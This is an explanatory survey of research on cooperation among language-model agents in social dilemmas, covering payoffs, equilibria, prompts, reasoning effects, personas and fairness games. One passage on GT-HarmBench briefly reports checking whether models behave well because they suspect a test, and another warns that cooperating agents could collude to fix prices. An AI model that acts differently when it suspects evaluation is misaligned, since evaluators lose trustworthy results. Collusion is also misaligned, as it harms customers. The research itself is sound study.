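# Cooperation among language-model agents in multi-agent simulations

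## Social dilemmas, cooperative AI and how the simulations work

Researchers study cooperation among AI agents by putting them in games and small simulated societies and recording whether they help one another when helping means giving something up. Each agent is a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model gets a role, a set of rules and a record of events, and it chooses actions in the simulation. Most of the games are social dilemmas, in which each party does better by being selfish, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does.

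The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation between language models, use these payoffs (the agent's points come first, then the partner's):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
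| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns the agent 3 points instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 1 point instead of 0 if the partner defects. Because defecting earns one more point either way, the agent does not need to guess what the partner will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation.

In symbols, let *p* be the probability that the agent cooperates and *q* the probability that its partner does. The agent's expected payoff is 1 + 2*q* − *p*. The agent controls only *p*, and raising *p* always lowers its payoff, while its partner's cooperation adds two points. Each agent can therefore give the other two points by giving up one of its own, and if both refuse, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 each would get if both cooperated.

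The public goods game extends this to a group. Three players each hold one unit, which they can keep or put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.5 and is split equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. Each player therefore gets 0.5 for every unit contributed, so a contributor gets back only half of their own unit. If *k* players contribute, a contributor ends with *k*/2 and a non-contributor with 1 + *k*/2. Three contributors earn 1.5 each, and three non-contributors earn 1 each. A lone free-rider, who shares in the pool without contributing, earns 2, while the two contributors earn 1 each. The dilemma exists whenever the factor is above 1, so that contributing helps the group, and below the number of players, so that the contributor still loses by it.

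### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone raises their payoff from 2 to 3. In the public goods game, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

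Some games take several steps of dominance reasoning to solve. In the traveler's dilemma, another of the *CoopEval* games, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both sellers get that price. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets it minus $2. Naming $5 never earns more than naming $4 and sometimes earns less, so a rational seller rules it out. The same argument then rules out $4 and then $3, so both sellers name $2. This reasoning requires each seller to be rational, to expect the other to be rational, and so on, which demands much more of a language model than comparing payoffs of 3 and 2.

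An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game may have several. Repeating the prisoner's dilemma with the same two players can add cooperative equilibria, because a player can then respond to a defection in a later round.

### Cooperative AI

The field that studies these problems got its name and scope largely from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). They define cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It covers games of pure common interest and games of mixed motives, where interests partly agree and partly clash. It excludes only games of pure conflict, such as chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues thought their own discipline had spent too much effort on pure conflict. By their rough count, 10–15% of machine-learning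 papers' citations to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

They also separate the field from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system want what its user or developer wants. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine that serves them. Cooperative AI takes the agents' preferences as given and studies the "horizontal" problem between parties whose interests all deserve consideration. The distinction matters because two agents could each serve their owners perfectly and still finish the prisoner's dilemma with 1 point each.

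Dafoe and colleagues name four capacities that cooperation may require, and they use a simple game to show where each one matters.

- Understanding. Two researchers choose a problem to work on. One strictly prefers problem C, and the other only wants company. If the second does not know the first one's preference, they may pick different problems, to the loss of both.
- Communication. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but a hunter who goes for it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. Both outcomes are equilibria, so knowing the payoffs is not enough. Saying "stag" helps, because a hunter whose partner believes the announcement has every reason to carry it out.
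- Commitment. Talk of this kind is weak in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who promises to cooperate still gains by defecting. What would work is a binding conditional promise, to cooperate if and only if the other does.
- Institutions. These are sets of rules, from informal norms to courts, which select among equilibria or change the payoffs themselves.

In 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider readership in a *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". They doubted that cooperative intelligence would arise as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, now funds research in the field.

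Joint welfare is always the welfare of a particular group. Agents that fix prices together cooperate well with each other but harm their customers, and Tewolde and colleagues add a warning about such collusion to their work.

### Able and disposed

A cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which agents chose the cooperative action, reflects both what a system can do and what it tends to do, which the foundation calls its capabilities and propensities. Games of pure common interest isolate capabilities fairly well. In Hanabi, a card game in which the whole team earns a single score, nobody gains by defecting, so when the language models in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) score badly, the cause is a lack of skill rather than a tendency to defect.

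Behavior in social dilemmas is harder to interpret. A model may defect because it has calculated that defecting gives it a higher payoff, or because it predicts that its partner will defect. It may also cooperate because it misread the payoffs. Cecilia Elena Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, worries most about this last case, since cooperation that results from strategic incompetence could give false reassurance about how more capable agents will behave.

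A high cooperation rate is not always the goal. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because few people would deploy an agent that cooperates with everyone and so can be exploited by anyone. It looks for agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present.

### One simulation, step by step

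The *CoopEval* prompts show how little a simulation needs. An ordinary computer program runs the game and calls the language model whenever a decision is needed.

1. The program sends the rules. The text tells the model that it is playing a decision-making game with another player and that its objective is to maximise its own total points. It spells out the four payoffs in sentences. The words "prisoner's dilemma", "cooperate" and "defect" do not appear, and the actions have the bare labels A0 and A1.
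2. If the game repeats, the program adds a record. This states that another round will follow with 80% probability, that the other player will see the chosen action, and how many rounds have already passed. It then lists both players' actions in the last three rounds.
3. The model answers. Most of the models first reason in writing. Each then gives a whole-number percentage for each action, adding up to 100. Tewolde and colleagues ask for percentages because language models are bad at acting randomly, even when they have worked out that they should.
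4. The program draws an action from those percentages, does the same for the other player, and looks up the points.
5. The program writes the two actions into the record, drops the oldest round, and sends the next prompt.

The record of past rounds serves as the agent's memory. The model retains nothing between calls, so it knows about earlier rounds only what the program includes in the prompt. Shortening the record from ten rounds to three therefore reduces what the agent can know about its partner. One-shot games, which agents play only once, have no record. Richer simulations such as GovSim, where agents harvest a shared resource and talk between harvests, use the same loop but include more in each prompt.

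Neutral labels are meant to stop a model from reciting what it has read about a famous game, but they don't always work. In an answer that Tewolde and colleagues reproduce, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, lists the four outcomes, calls the game a classic prisoner's dilemma, derives the formula 1 + 2*q* − *p* and assigns 100% probability to A1.

### Choices that differ between studies

In self-play a model meets copies of itself, and in cross-play it meets other models. Self-play is common and easy to run, but it can overstate how much a model cooperates with others. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the models with at least 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with copies of themselves and with one another. When the partner was an 8-billion-parameter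 model that tends to defect, every pairing ended in mutual defection. Both effects were weaker when the models reasoned in writing first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a similar pattern. For most of the 16 models that played in both settings, the cooperation rate in self-play was at least as high as the rate with other models, so self-play rates are best read as upper limits.

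A third kind of opponent is a fixed program. It follows a strategy, a rule that uses the history of play to set the probability of cooperating. The simplest strategies ignore the history and always make the same move. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) draws on a public collection of 240 strategies. Because the experimenter knows exactly how the program will respond, any difference in the model's play between programs must come from the model. An agent that cooperates with a reciprocating program but not with one that always defects is responding to its partner, while an agent that plays the same against both probably is not.

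**Instructions to maximise points.** Tewolde and colleagues instruct every agent to maximise its own points, on the grounds that the payoffs must capture everything the agent cares about for the game to remain a dilemma. Suppose cooperating takes one point from the agent and gives its partner two. If the agent values each of its partner's points at *w* of its own, it should cooperate whenever *w* exceeds one half. The instruction is meant to rule out such concern for the partner, which suits a study of whether rules can make selfish agents cooperate. It suits a study of natural dispositions much less, because an agent that defects may only be following the instruction.

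If both players know that round ten is the last, neither can lose future cooperation by defecting in it, so both defect. Round nine then cannot influence round ten, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dafoe and colleagues note that this requires each player to know the game's length, know that the other knows it, and so on, for at least as many levels as there are rounds. Most designs avoid the problem with an uncertain ending. With an 80% chance of another round after each one, a game lasts five rounds on average. Tewolde and colleagues always run 15 rounds, but weight each round's score by the chance of reaching that round. They criticise studies that describe an uncertain ending to the model and then average all rounds equally, because the score then reflects a different game from the one in the prompt.

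Letting agents talk freely doesn't change the payoffs, so in theory it cannot produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained on human text may still respond to promises, but only experiments can show whether they do. Unlike free conversation, binding arrangements change the game itself.

The most common measures are the cooperation rate and welfare, the group's total payoff. *CoopEval* rescales payoffs so that 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for universal cooperation. In the two games described first, the group's average on this scale equals its cooperation rate, because each cooperative choice adds the same amount to the group's total: one point in the prisoner's dilemma and half a unit in the public goods game. A single agent's score can fall outside the 0 to 1 range. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator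 gets −1, so a high individual score can come from exploitation as easily as from cooperation.

### From Axelrod's tournaments to language models

The simulation method predates language-model agents. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, so the first tournament already included cross-play, self-play and a fixed opponent. The winner was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament with a field of 63, where Axelrod no longer told entrants how long the matches would be.

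Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate related strategy came first in 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so another run might have had a different winner. The rerun also found that the original set of entries especially favoured tit-for-tat. Rankings of language models based on scores against one particular group of opponents may likewise depend on which opponents are included.

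From the 1990s, researchers replaced hand-written programs with agents that learn by reinforcement, meaning trial and error guided by rewards. When such agents learn independently in one-shot dilemmas, they tend to end up defecting. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced the payoff table with small simulated worlds where agents gather fruit or hunt in packs. Cooperation in these worlds is a property of an agent's whole course of behaviour rather than of any single move, and it varied with conditions such as how plentiful the fruit was.

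The two older kinds of agent, reinforcement learners and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, have to be built for a particular game. A language model can read the rules of any game in plain English, so Tewolde and colleagues could put the same six models through four dilemmas and several sets of rules, for more than 50,000 decisions in all. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) extends the approach to populations of hundreds. However, a language model's strategy is harder to inspect. Tit-for-tat fits in one line of code, and a reinforcement learner has a reward that its designer wrote down, but nobody wrote the strategy a language model follows. Experimenters have to infer it from the model's moves and any reasons it gives for them.

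## One-shot choices: instructions, wording and reasoning

In a one-shot game, the agent has no information about its partner's past, and no later round will reward or punish its choice. Defection strictly dominates in the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent maximizing its own points should defect regardless of the story around the payoffs, their units or the language of the prompt. Language models often cooperate instead, and their choices change with these details.

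GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cooperated at very different rates in two experiments. In Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), each player received 100 points and could keep them or give them to a partner, who would receive double. These payoffs are those of the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 100. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials, but only about half the time in the two-player dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues.

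The prompts differ in two ways that probably matter. Tewolde and colleagues told GPT-4o to maximise its own total points and to think step by step before answering. Li and Shirado stated no goal and asked for no reasoning, adding only that everything else, including "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction", was uncertain.

### Goals and stories

A prompt that states no goal leaves the purpose of the points open to interpretation. GPT-4o's 95% cooperation rate need not reflect an arithmetic mistake, because a moderately generous player would also cooperate. The same choice would be an error if the prompt told the model to maximise its own points.

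A goal that names a shared benefit should make agents cooperate more. The closest early test is *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), which examined whether the story or the payoffs mattered more. The five stories were a summit of two heads of state, a meeting of two CEOs, a negotiation over environmental rules, two colleagues competing for promotion, and two friends choosing a code of conduct. Lorè and Heydari combined each story with four games and ran every combination 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, snowdrift (also called chicken) and prisoner's delight. In snowdrift, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, while in prisoner's delight, cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does.

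In the story about friends, GPT-4 cooperated in all four games. In the other stories it mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and prisoner's delight and defected in the other two. GPT-4 explained its choice between friends partly by saying that the game would happen only once, which left no chance to repair a betrayal. Game theorists usually treat a single meeting as a reason to defect. GPT-3.5 often defected even in prisoner's delight, and in one explanation it ranked 2 points above 3. Its low cooperation rate therefore reflects confusion at least as much as selfishness.

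The prompts in the appendix tell the CEO to seek the largest profit for the firm and the friend to pick what is most beneficial for the friendship. Because the story and the goal changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them affected GPT-4's choices. A smaller problem is that two cooperators earn 5 points each, but if only one player defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator 2, so a pair that cared only about its total would prefer one of them to defect.

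*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,535 high-stakes stories, came closer to separating the story from the payoffs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 turned entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, into stories that each had the structure of one of six two-player games. It then scored the drafts for realism and for fit with the intended game, and about 15% failed. In one of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must either commit to verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or push ahead, while a rival faces the same choice. The story gives the payoffs in words, describing the outcome of limiting while the rival accelerates, for example, as "by far my worst case".

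Each of fifteen models played against a copy of itself. The models took the action that was best for the pair in 61% of cases overall and in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Rates ranged from 98% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. In chicken, where a clash is disastrous for both players, the average was 77%. Almost every model scored 100% in a small control set with no conflict of interest, so the models probably did not defect because they misunderstood the stories.

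Cobben and colleagues also found that adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of choices that were best for the pair by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models accounted for most of the fall. The share barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and it rose for Grok. When given only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, without the stories, models chose defection, the equilibrium action, 91% of the time on average.

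The stories probably raise cooperation because they contain more than the payoffs. The minister's story mentions accidental escalation, moral costs and public fear of uncontrollable weapons. A model that chooses limits may be considering people who are not players, whose interests the listed payoffs leave out. If so, its 98% or 75% reflects concern about consequences in the world as well as willingness to cooperate with a partner. A model might also behave well because it suspects a test. Another model read the written reasoning of ten of the models and found signs of such suspicion in only 0.34% of cases, though it could detect only suspicions that the models wrote down.

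The order of the options can also matter. In coordination games, where two players need to pick the same option, success fell by 10.5 points when Cobben and colleagues shuffled the list, because many models had been picking the first option. The team did not repeat this test in the dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues, Li and Shirado, and Lorè and Heydari all listed the cooperative action first in their prisoner's dilemma prompts, so a habit of choosing the first option would have inflated cooperation in that game.

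### The size of the stakes

Multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by a positive number λ changes the agent's expected payoff to λ(1 + 2*q* − *p*). This still falls as *p*, the agent's own probability of cooperating, rises, so the best choice is the same whether the game is played for cents or for thousands of dollars. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices also stay the same when the payoffs are scaled.

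Han and colleagues used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation in which each agent tries to minimise its penalty. Two cooperators get a penalty of 2 each, and two defectors get 6 each. A lone defector gets 0 and the partner gets 10. The prompt announces the number of rounds, so reasoning backwards from the last round leads to defection throughout, as in a one-shot game. Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The prompts also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Five commercial models played copies of themselves in 10,000 games.

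The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors. The last two columns give the persona effect, which is the cooperation rate of agents with the cooperative line minus that of agents with the selfish line, in percentage points.

| Model | Cooperation rate, lowest to highest | Persona effect, factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, factors 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
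| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% to 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% to 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% to 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% to 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% to 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes. The largest changes came at the low end of the scale, and going from ordinary to very large penalties had no consistent effect. The models changed in different directions, so the five-model average varied by only 15 points. Han and colleagues list several possible causes. The interrogation story and the persona line stay the same as the penalties grow, so their influence relative to the penalties may change. Decimals such as 0.02 are rarer in text than whole numbers, and models split them into tokens differently. Developers may also train their models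 differently, or the models may have learned a distorted version of how people react to stakes. The experiment was not designed in a way that could separate these causes.

In a single-round public goods game, OpenAI's o1 cooperated somewhat more when Li and Shirado gave it more points to start with. The hundredfold difference in payoffs between the two versions of GPT-4o's prisoner's dilemma may therefore have contributed to the gap in its cooperation rates, 95% in one and about half in the other.

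### Language and persona

The effect of the penalties' size depended on the language. Within every model, the range of cooperation rates across the ten factors was about twice as wide in some languages as in others, and it was widest in English for four of the five models. No language was the most cooperative for all models. Han and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to culture, because the prompts are not exact translations. The Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. A model that took this to mean seeking the larger number would cooperate every time, since cooperating always brings the larger penalty. The wording of the goal could therefore explain some of the apparent language effect.

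The persona lines also had unexpected effects. With ordinary penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated about 20 points more under the cooperative line, but with tiny penalties the effect reversed. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, at every size of penalty. One possible reason is that a "cooperative" suspect is usually one who talks to the police, which is the selfish move in the traditional version of the dilemma. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for the reversal in Claude and Gemini.

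Longer personas gave milder results. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short biographies of Portuguese characters, such as a trusting psychology student, a car salesman who always thinks of his own gain, and a mechanic cheated by business partners. Four small open models played these characters in European Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona. In each of 15 rounds, the players talked and then chose to split or steal. If both split, each earned 3 points. If both stole, each earned 1. If only one stole, that player earned 5 and the other earned 0.

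Over 160 sessions, both players split in roughly 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Trusting and dutiful characters split most reliably. Self-interested ones stole more often, and a group labelled analytical had the lowest share of mutual splits. The analytical group contained only two characters, and each character played eight sessions, so the evidence for this ranking is weak. The choice of model had a clearer effect. Microsoft's phi4 and Mistral's Ministral 3 split in every round of most sessions, largely regardless of the character, while Google's two Gemma models varied their play.

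### Reasoning

In a 2012 study, Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. They concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish on reflection, an interpretation that other researchers dispute. Li and Shirado, who took their title from that study, asked whether language models show the same pattern.

Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game for four players. Each player either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pool that is doubled and split equally. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then made it write out a set number of reasoning steps before answering. With five or six steps, the cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. In a separate test, they told GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and consider the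 outcomes before answering again, which cut cooperation by 57.7%.

Next they compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. They tested one pair from each of four companies in 100 trials per game. The table shows how many times each model cooperated.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
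|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The OpenAI and Google reasoning models cooperated far less than their non-reasoning counterparts. But DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 kept cooperating while it reasoned, so reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for defection. The paired models may also differ in more than reasoning. The experiment that varied only GPT-4o's reasoning steps avoids this problem, and it also found that reasoning reduced cooperation.

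The effect also spread through groups. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, without announcing that it would repeat. Groups of only GPT-4o earned more than five times as much as groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. GPT-4o then contributed less and less, which lowered the whole group's earnings, and groups with two of each model ended below 50% cooperation.

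The simplest explanation is that deliberation leads the model to the dominant move. In one of GPT-4o's five-step chains, the model clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, compared them, and ensured its "self-interest", although the prompt contained no instruction to be self-interested. Defection gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a chain of thought that compares the payoffs from one player's side will favor it.

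This cannot be the whole explanation, because models from all four companies also gave less in the dictator game when they reasoned. In that game, the model only decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none, and it needs no calculation to see that it ends up with more by keeping them. DeepSeek's average gift, for example, fell from 49 points to 28. Reasoning seems to make these models give more weight to their own points, as well as showing them which move earns more.

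Li and Shirado suggest a broader explanation, in which training on human feedback makes the quick answer generous, while reasoning methods descend from techniques for beating experts at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The first part fits GPT-4o and Claude. It only partly fits DeepSeek-V3, which gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game but mostly defected in the other two games. The second part is speculation about history, and Claude 3.7 is a counterexample to any claim that reasoning must make a model competitive.

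Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points. Every recent model almost always defected in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. They suggest that developers now train even ordinary models on text from reasoning models, so these models may defect without writing out the reasoning that once led to that choice. The evidence on models that do not reason is thin, because only Gemini 3 Flash in its non-reasoning setting answered without writing anything out. Qwen3-30B is not a reasoning model, but the prompt told it to think step by step.

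The instruction is a competing explanation. A model that already has a selfish goal has less to discover by reasoning, so both studies can be right. GPT-4o's results in the public goods game give a rough idea of how much the goal and the reasoning each matter. In both studies a contributor gets back half of each unit contributed. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time with neither a goal nor reasoning, 33% with 15 steps of reasoning and no goal, and about 20% when Tewolde and colleagues gave it both. Reasoning seems to account for most of the fall from 96% to 20%, although the group sizes and the pool's growth also differed between the studies.

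The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons at all. Cobben and colleagues had a model classify 12,255 pieces of written reasoning from four models. Reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 points more common before outcomes that were bad for the pair, and reasoning about total welfare was 21 points more common before good ones. These are correlations, and the written reasons may not have driven the choices. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning in these tests and cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemma stories.

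### Why the baseline rates disagree

Similar models, sometimes the same ones, almost always defect in one study and cooperate in most decisions in another. Differences between the prompts explain much of this conflict. Welfare in the table runs from 0, when every agent defects, to 1, when every agent cooperates.

| Experiment | Goal in the prompt | Rounds | Partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
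| Li and Shirado, prisoner's dilemma, no reasoning | None | 1 | Unnamed participant | 95–100% cooperation in three models, 3% in the fourth |
| Cobben and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma stories | Implied by the story | 1 | Copy of itself | 47% cooperation |
| Tewolde and colleagues, four one-shot dilemmas | Own points | 1 | All six models | Welfare 0.07 |
| Tewolde and colleagues, the same dilemmas repeated | Own points | 80% chance of another | All six models | Welfare 0.59 |
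| Han and colleagues | Lowest own penalty, except in Arabic and Chinese | 10, announced | Copy of itself | 27–91% cooperation |
| Leon and colleagues | In character | 15 | GPT-4.1 mini, with talk | Both split in 74% of rounds |

Repetition is the best-supported explanation, because Tewolde and colleagues kept the models, the payoffs and the selfish goal fixed and still saw welfare rise from 0.07 to 0.59. It is consistent for a model to defect in a single round and cooperate over many, since its partner can respond in the longer game.

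The goal given to the models and the use of a story together explain much of the difference between the one-shot results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected when instructed to maximise points, but they cooperated in 75%, 59% and 18%, respectively, of the prisoner's dilemmas that Cobben and colleagues presented as stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about as often when the stories included numbers, so payoffs alone cannot explain its defection elsewhere. The selfish instruction or the lack of a story must account for most of that defection, but these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

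Partners matter less in one-shot games, where an agent cannot see and respond to their moves, and they affect its score more than its choice. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of outcomes that were best for the pair fell by 6 percentage points on average, mostly at the expense of the most cooperative models. Over repeated rounds, a partner can also affect the agent's choices. In the study by Leon and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini seldom stole from a partner who split, so the small models had little to retaliate against.

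Han and colleagues' results fit this account least well. Their English prompt combined a selfish goal with an announced last round, and theory predicts defection under both, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated in at least 68% of decisions at every penalty size. The models may not have reasoned backwards from round ten, or the interrogation story and the persona lines may have outweighed the goal. Testing these explanations would require running the same models through every combination of goal, story and number of rounds, which none of these experiments did.

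## Fairness in offers and divisions

An agent may cooperate in a one-shot game because it dislikes ending up with more than its partner. Researchers look for this dislike in two games about dividing money, where the only choices are how much one player gives and how little the other will accept.

In the dictator game, which Li and Shirado also used, the partner has no say, so a purely selfish player keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests a division and the other (the responder) can accept or reject it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If the proposer offers $1 out of $100, for example, the responder gets $1 by accepting and $0 by rejecting, and the game ends there, so rejecting cannot bring a better offer later. A purely selfish responder therefore accepts any offer above zero, and a selfish proposer who expects this offers as little as possible.

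People behave differently, with human dictators giving away about 28% on average in a 2011 meta-study by Christoph Engel. Human proposers typically offer 40% to 50% (Araujo and Uhlig, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, 2026), and responders often turn down low offers. A proposer may be generous only from fear of rejection, but a dictator's split can't be rejected, so a dictator's gift is better evidence of concern for the other player.

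### Inequity aversion

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for such behaviour. It describes inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes whether one is behind or ahead. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the first player's utility is:

U = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The weight α, often called envy, is the utility a player loses for each point they are behind. The weight β, often called guilt, is the utility they lose for each point they are ahead. Both weights are zero for a selfish player. In people, α is usually larger than β.

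In an ultimatum game over a sum of 1, a responder who accepts a share *s* of less than half ends up 1 − 2*s* behind the proposer, so accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects when *s* is below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 25% when α is 0.5 and a third when α is 1. It stays below one half for any α, so the responder always accepts an even split.

The formula also predicts that a dictator gives exactly half if β is above one half and nothing if β is below it, because each dollar given away shrinks the dictator's lead by two dollars. The dictator never gives more than half when α and β are positive, since that would leave the dictator both poorer and behind the recipient.

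In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, inequity aversion changes the best reply:

- If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives 2 points each and no inequality. Defecting gives 3 points but puts the agent 3 ahead, so it is worth 3 − 3β. Cooperating is at least as good when β is at least 1/3.
- If the partner defects, cooperating gives 0 points and puts the agent 3 behind, which is worth −3α. Defecting gives 1 point each, so the agent defects.

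An agent with β of at least 1/3 therefore cooperates if its partner does and defects if not. This conditional cooperation comes from a taste for fairness alone, without any later round in which to reward or punish. When both players have such a taste, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one.

The agent still has to choose before it sees its partner's move. If α is 0 and β is 0.5, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. Raising α to 0.5 increases this threshold to 83%, because being exploited then lowers the agent's utility more. Two fair-minded agents can therefore both defect if neither thinks the other is likely enough to cooperate.

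### Early experiments

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, gave GPT models the written record of an experiment in which a person with a title and surname, such as Ms. Olson, receives an ultimatum offer. The model filled in whether the person accepted. The largest model's answers were consistent with human results and varied somewhat with the person's gender. This design measures what a model predicts people will do, which may differ from what it would choose as a player.

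Other researchers soon had the model play the games itself. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, reran published dictator games with the model assigned different personas. Brookins and DeBacker (2023) found that GPT-3.5 was more inclined than people to fairness and cooperation in the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. Leng and Yuan (2024) examined a model's reasoning along with its choices, breaking each decision down into state, understanding, value and action.

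Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had two copies of GPT-4 play a five-round ultimatum game over $100 a round. Guo prompted every player to pretend to be a human who maximises payoffs and thinks strategically, then added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness" to the prompt. Guo ran 100 games for each pairing.

| Proposer | Responder | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
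| Selfish | Selfish | $28.55 | 5.0% |
| Selfish | Fair | $30.94 | 17.8% |
| Fair | Selfish | $38.83 | 0.6% |
| Fair | Fair | $40.28 | 4.4% |

The fair proposers' offers matched the human average of about 40%. But one phrase in the prompt moved offers by about ten dollars, so the match depends as much on that phrase as on GPT-4. Proposers also behaved like bargainers, cutting their offers by up to $3.70 on average after an acceptance and raising them by $4 to $8 after a rejection.

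### Offers and rejections in newer models

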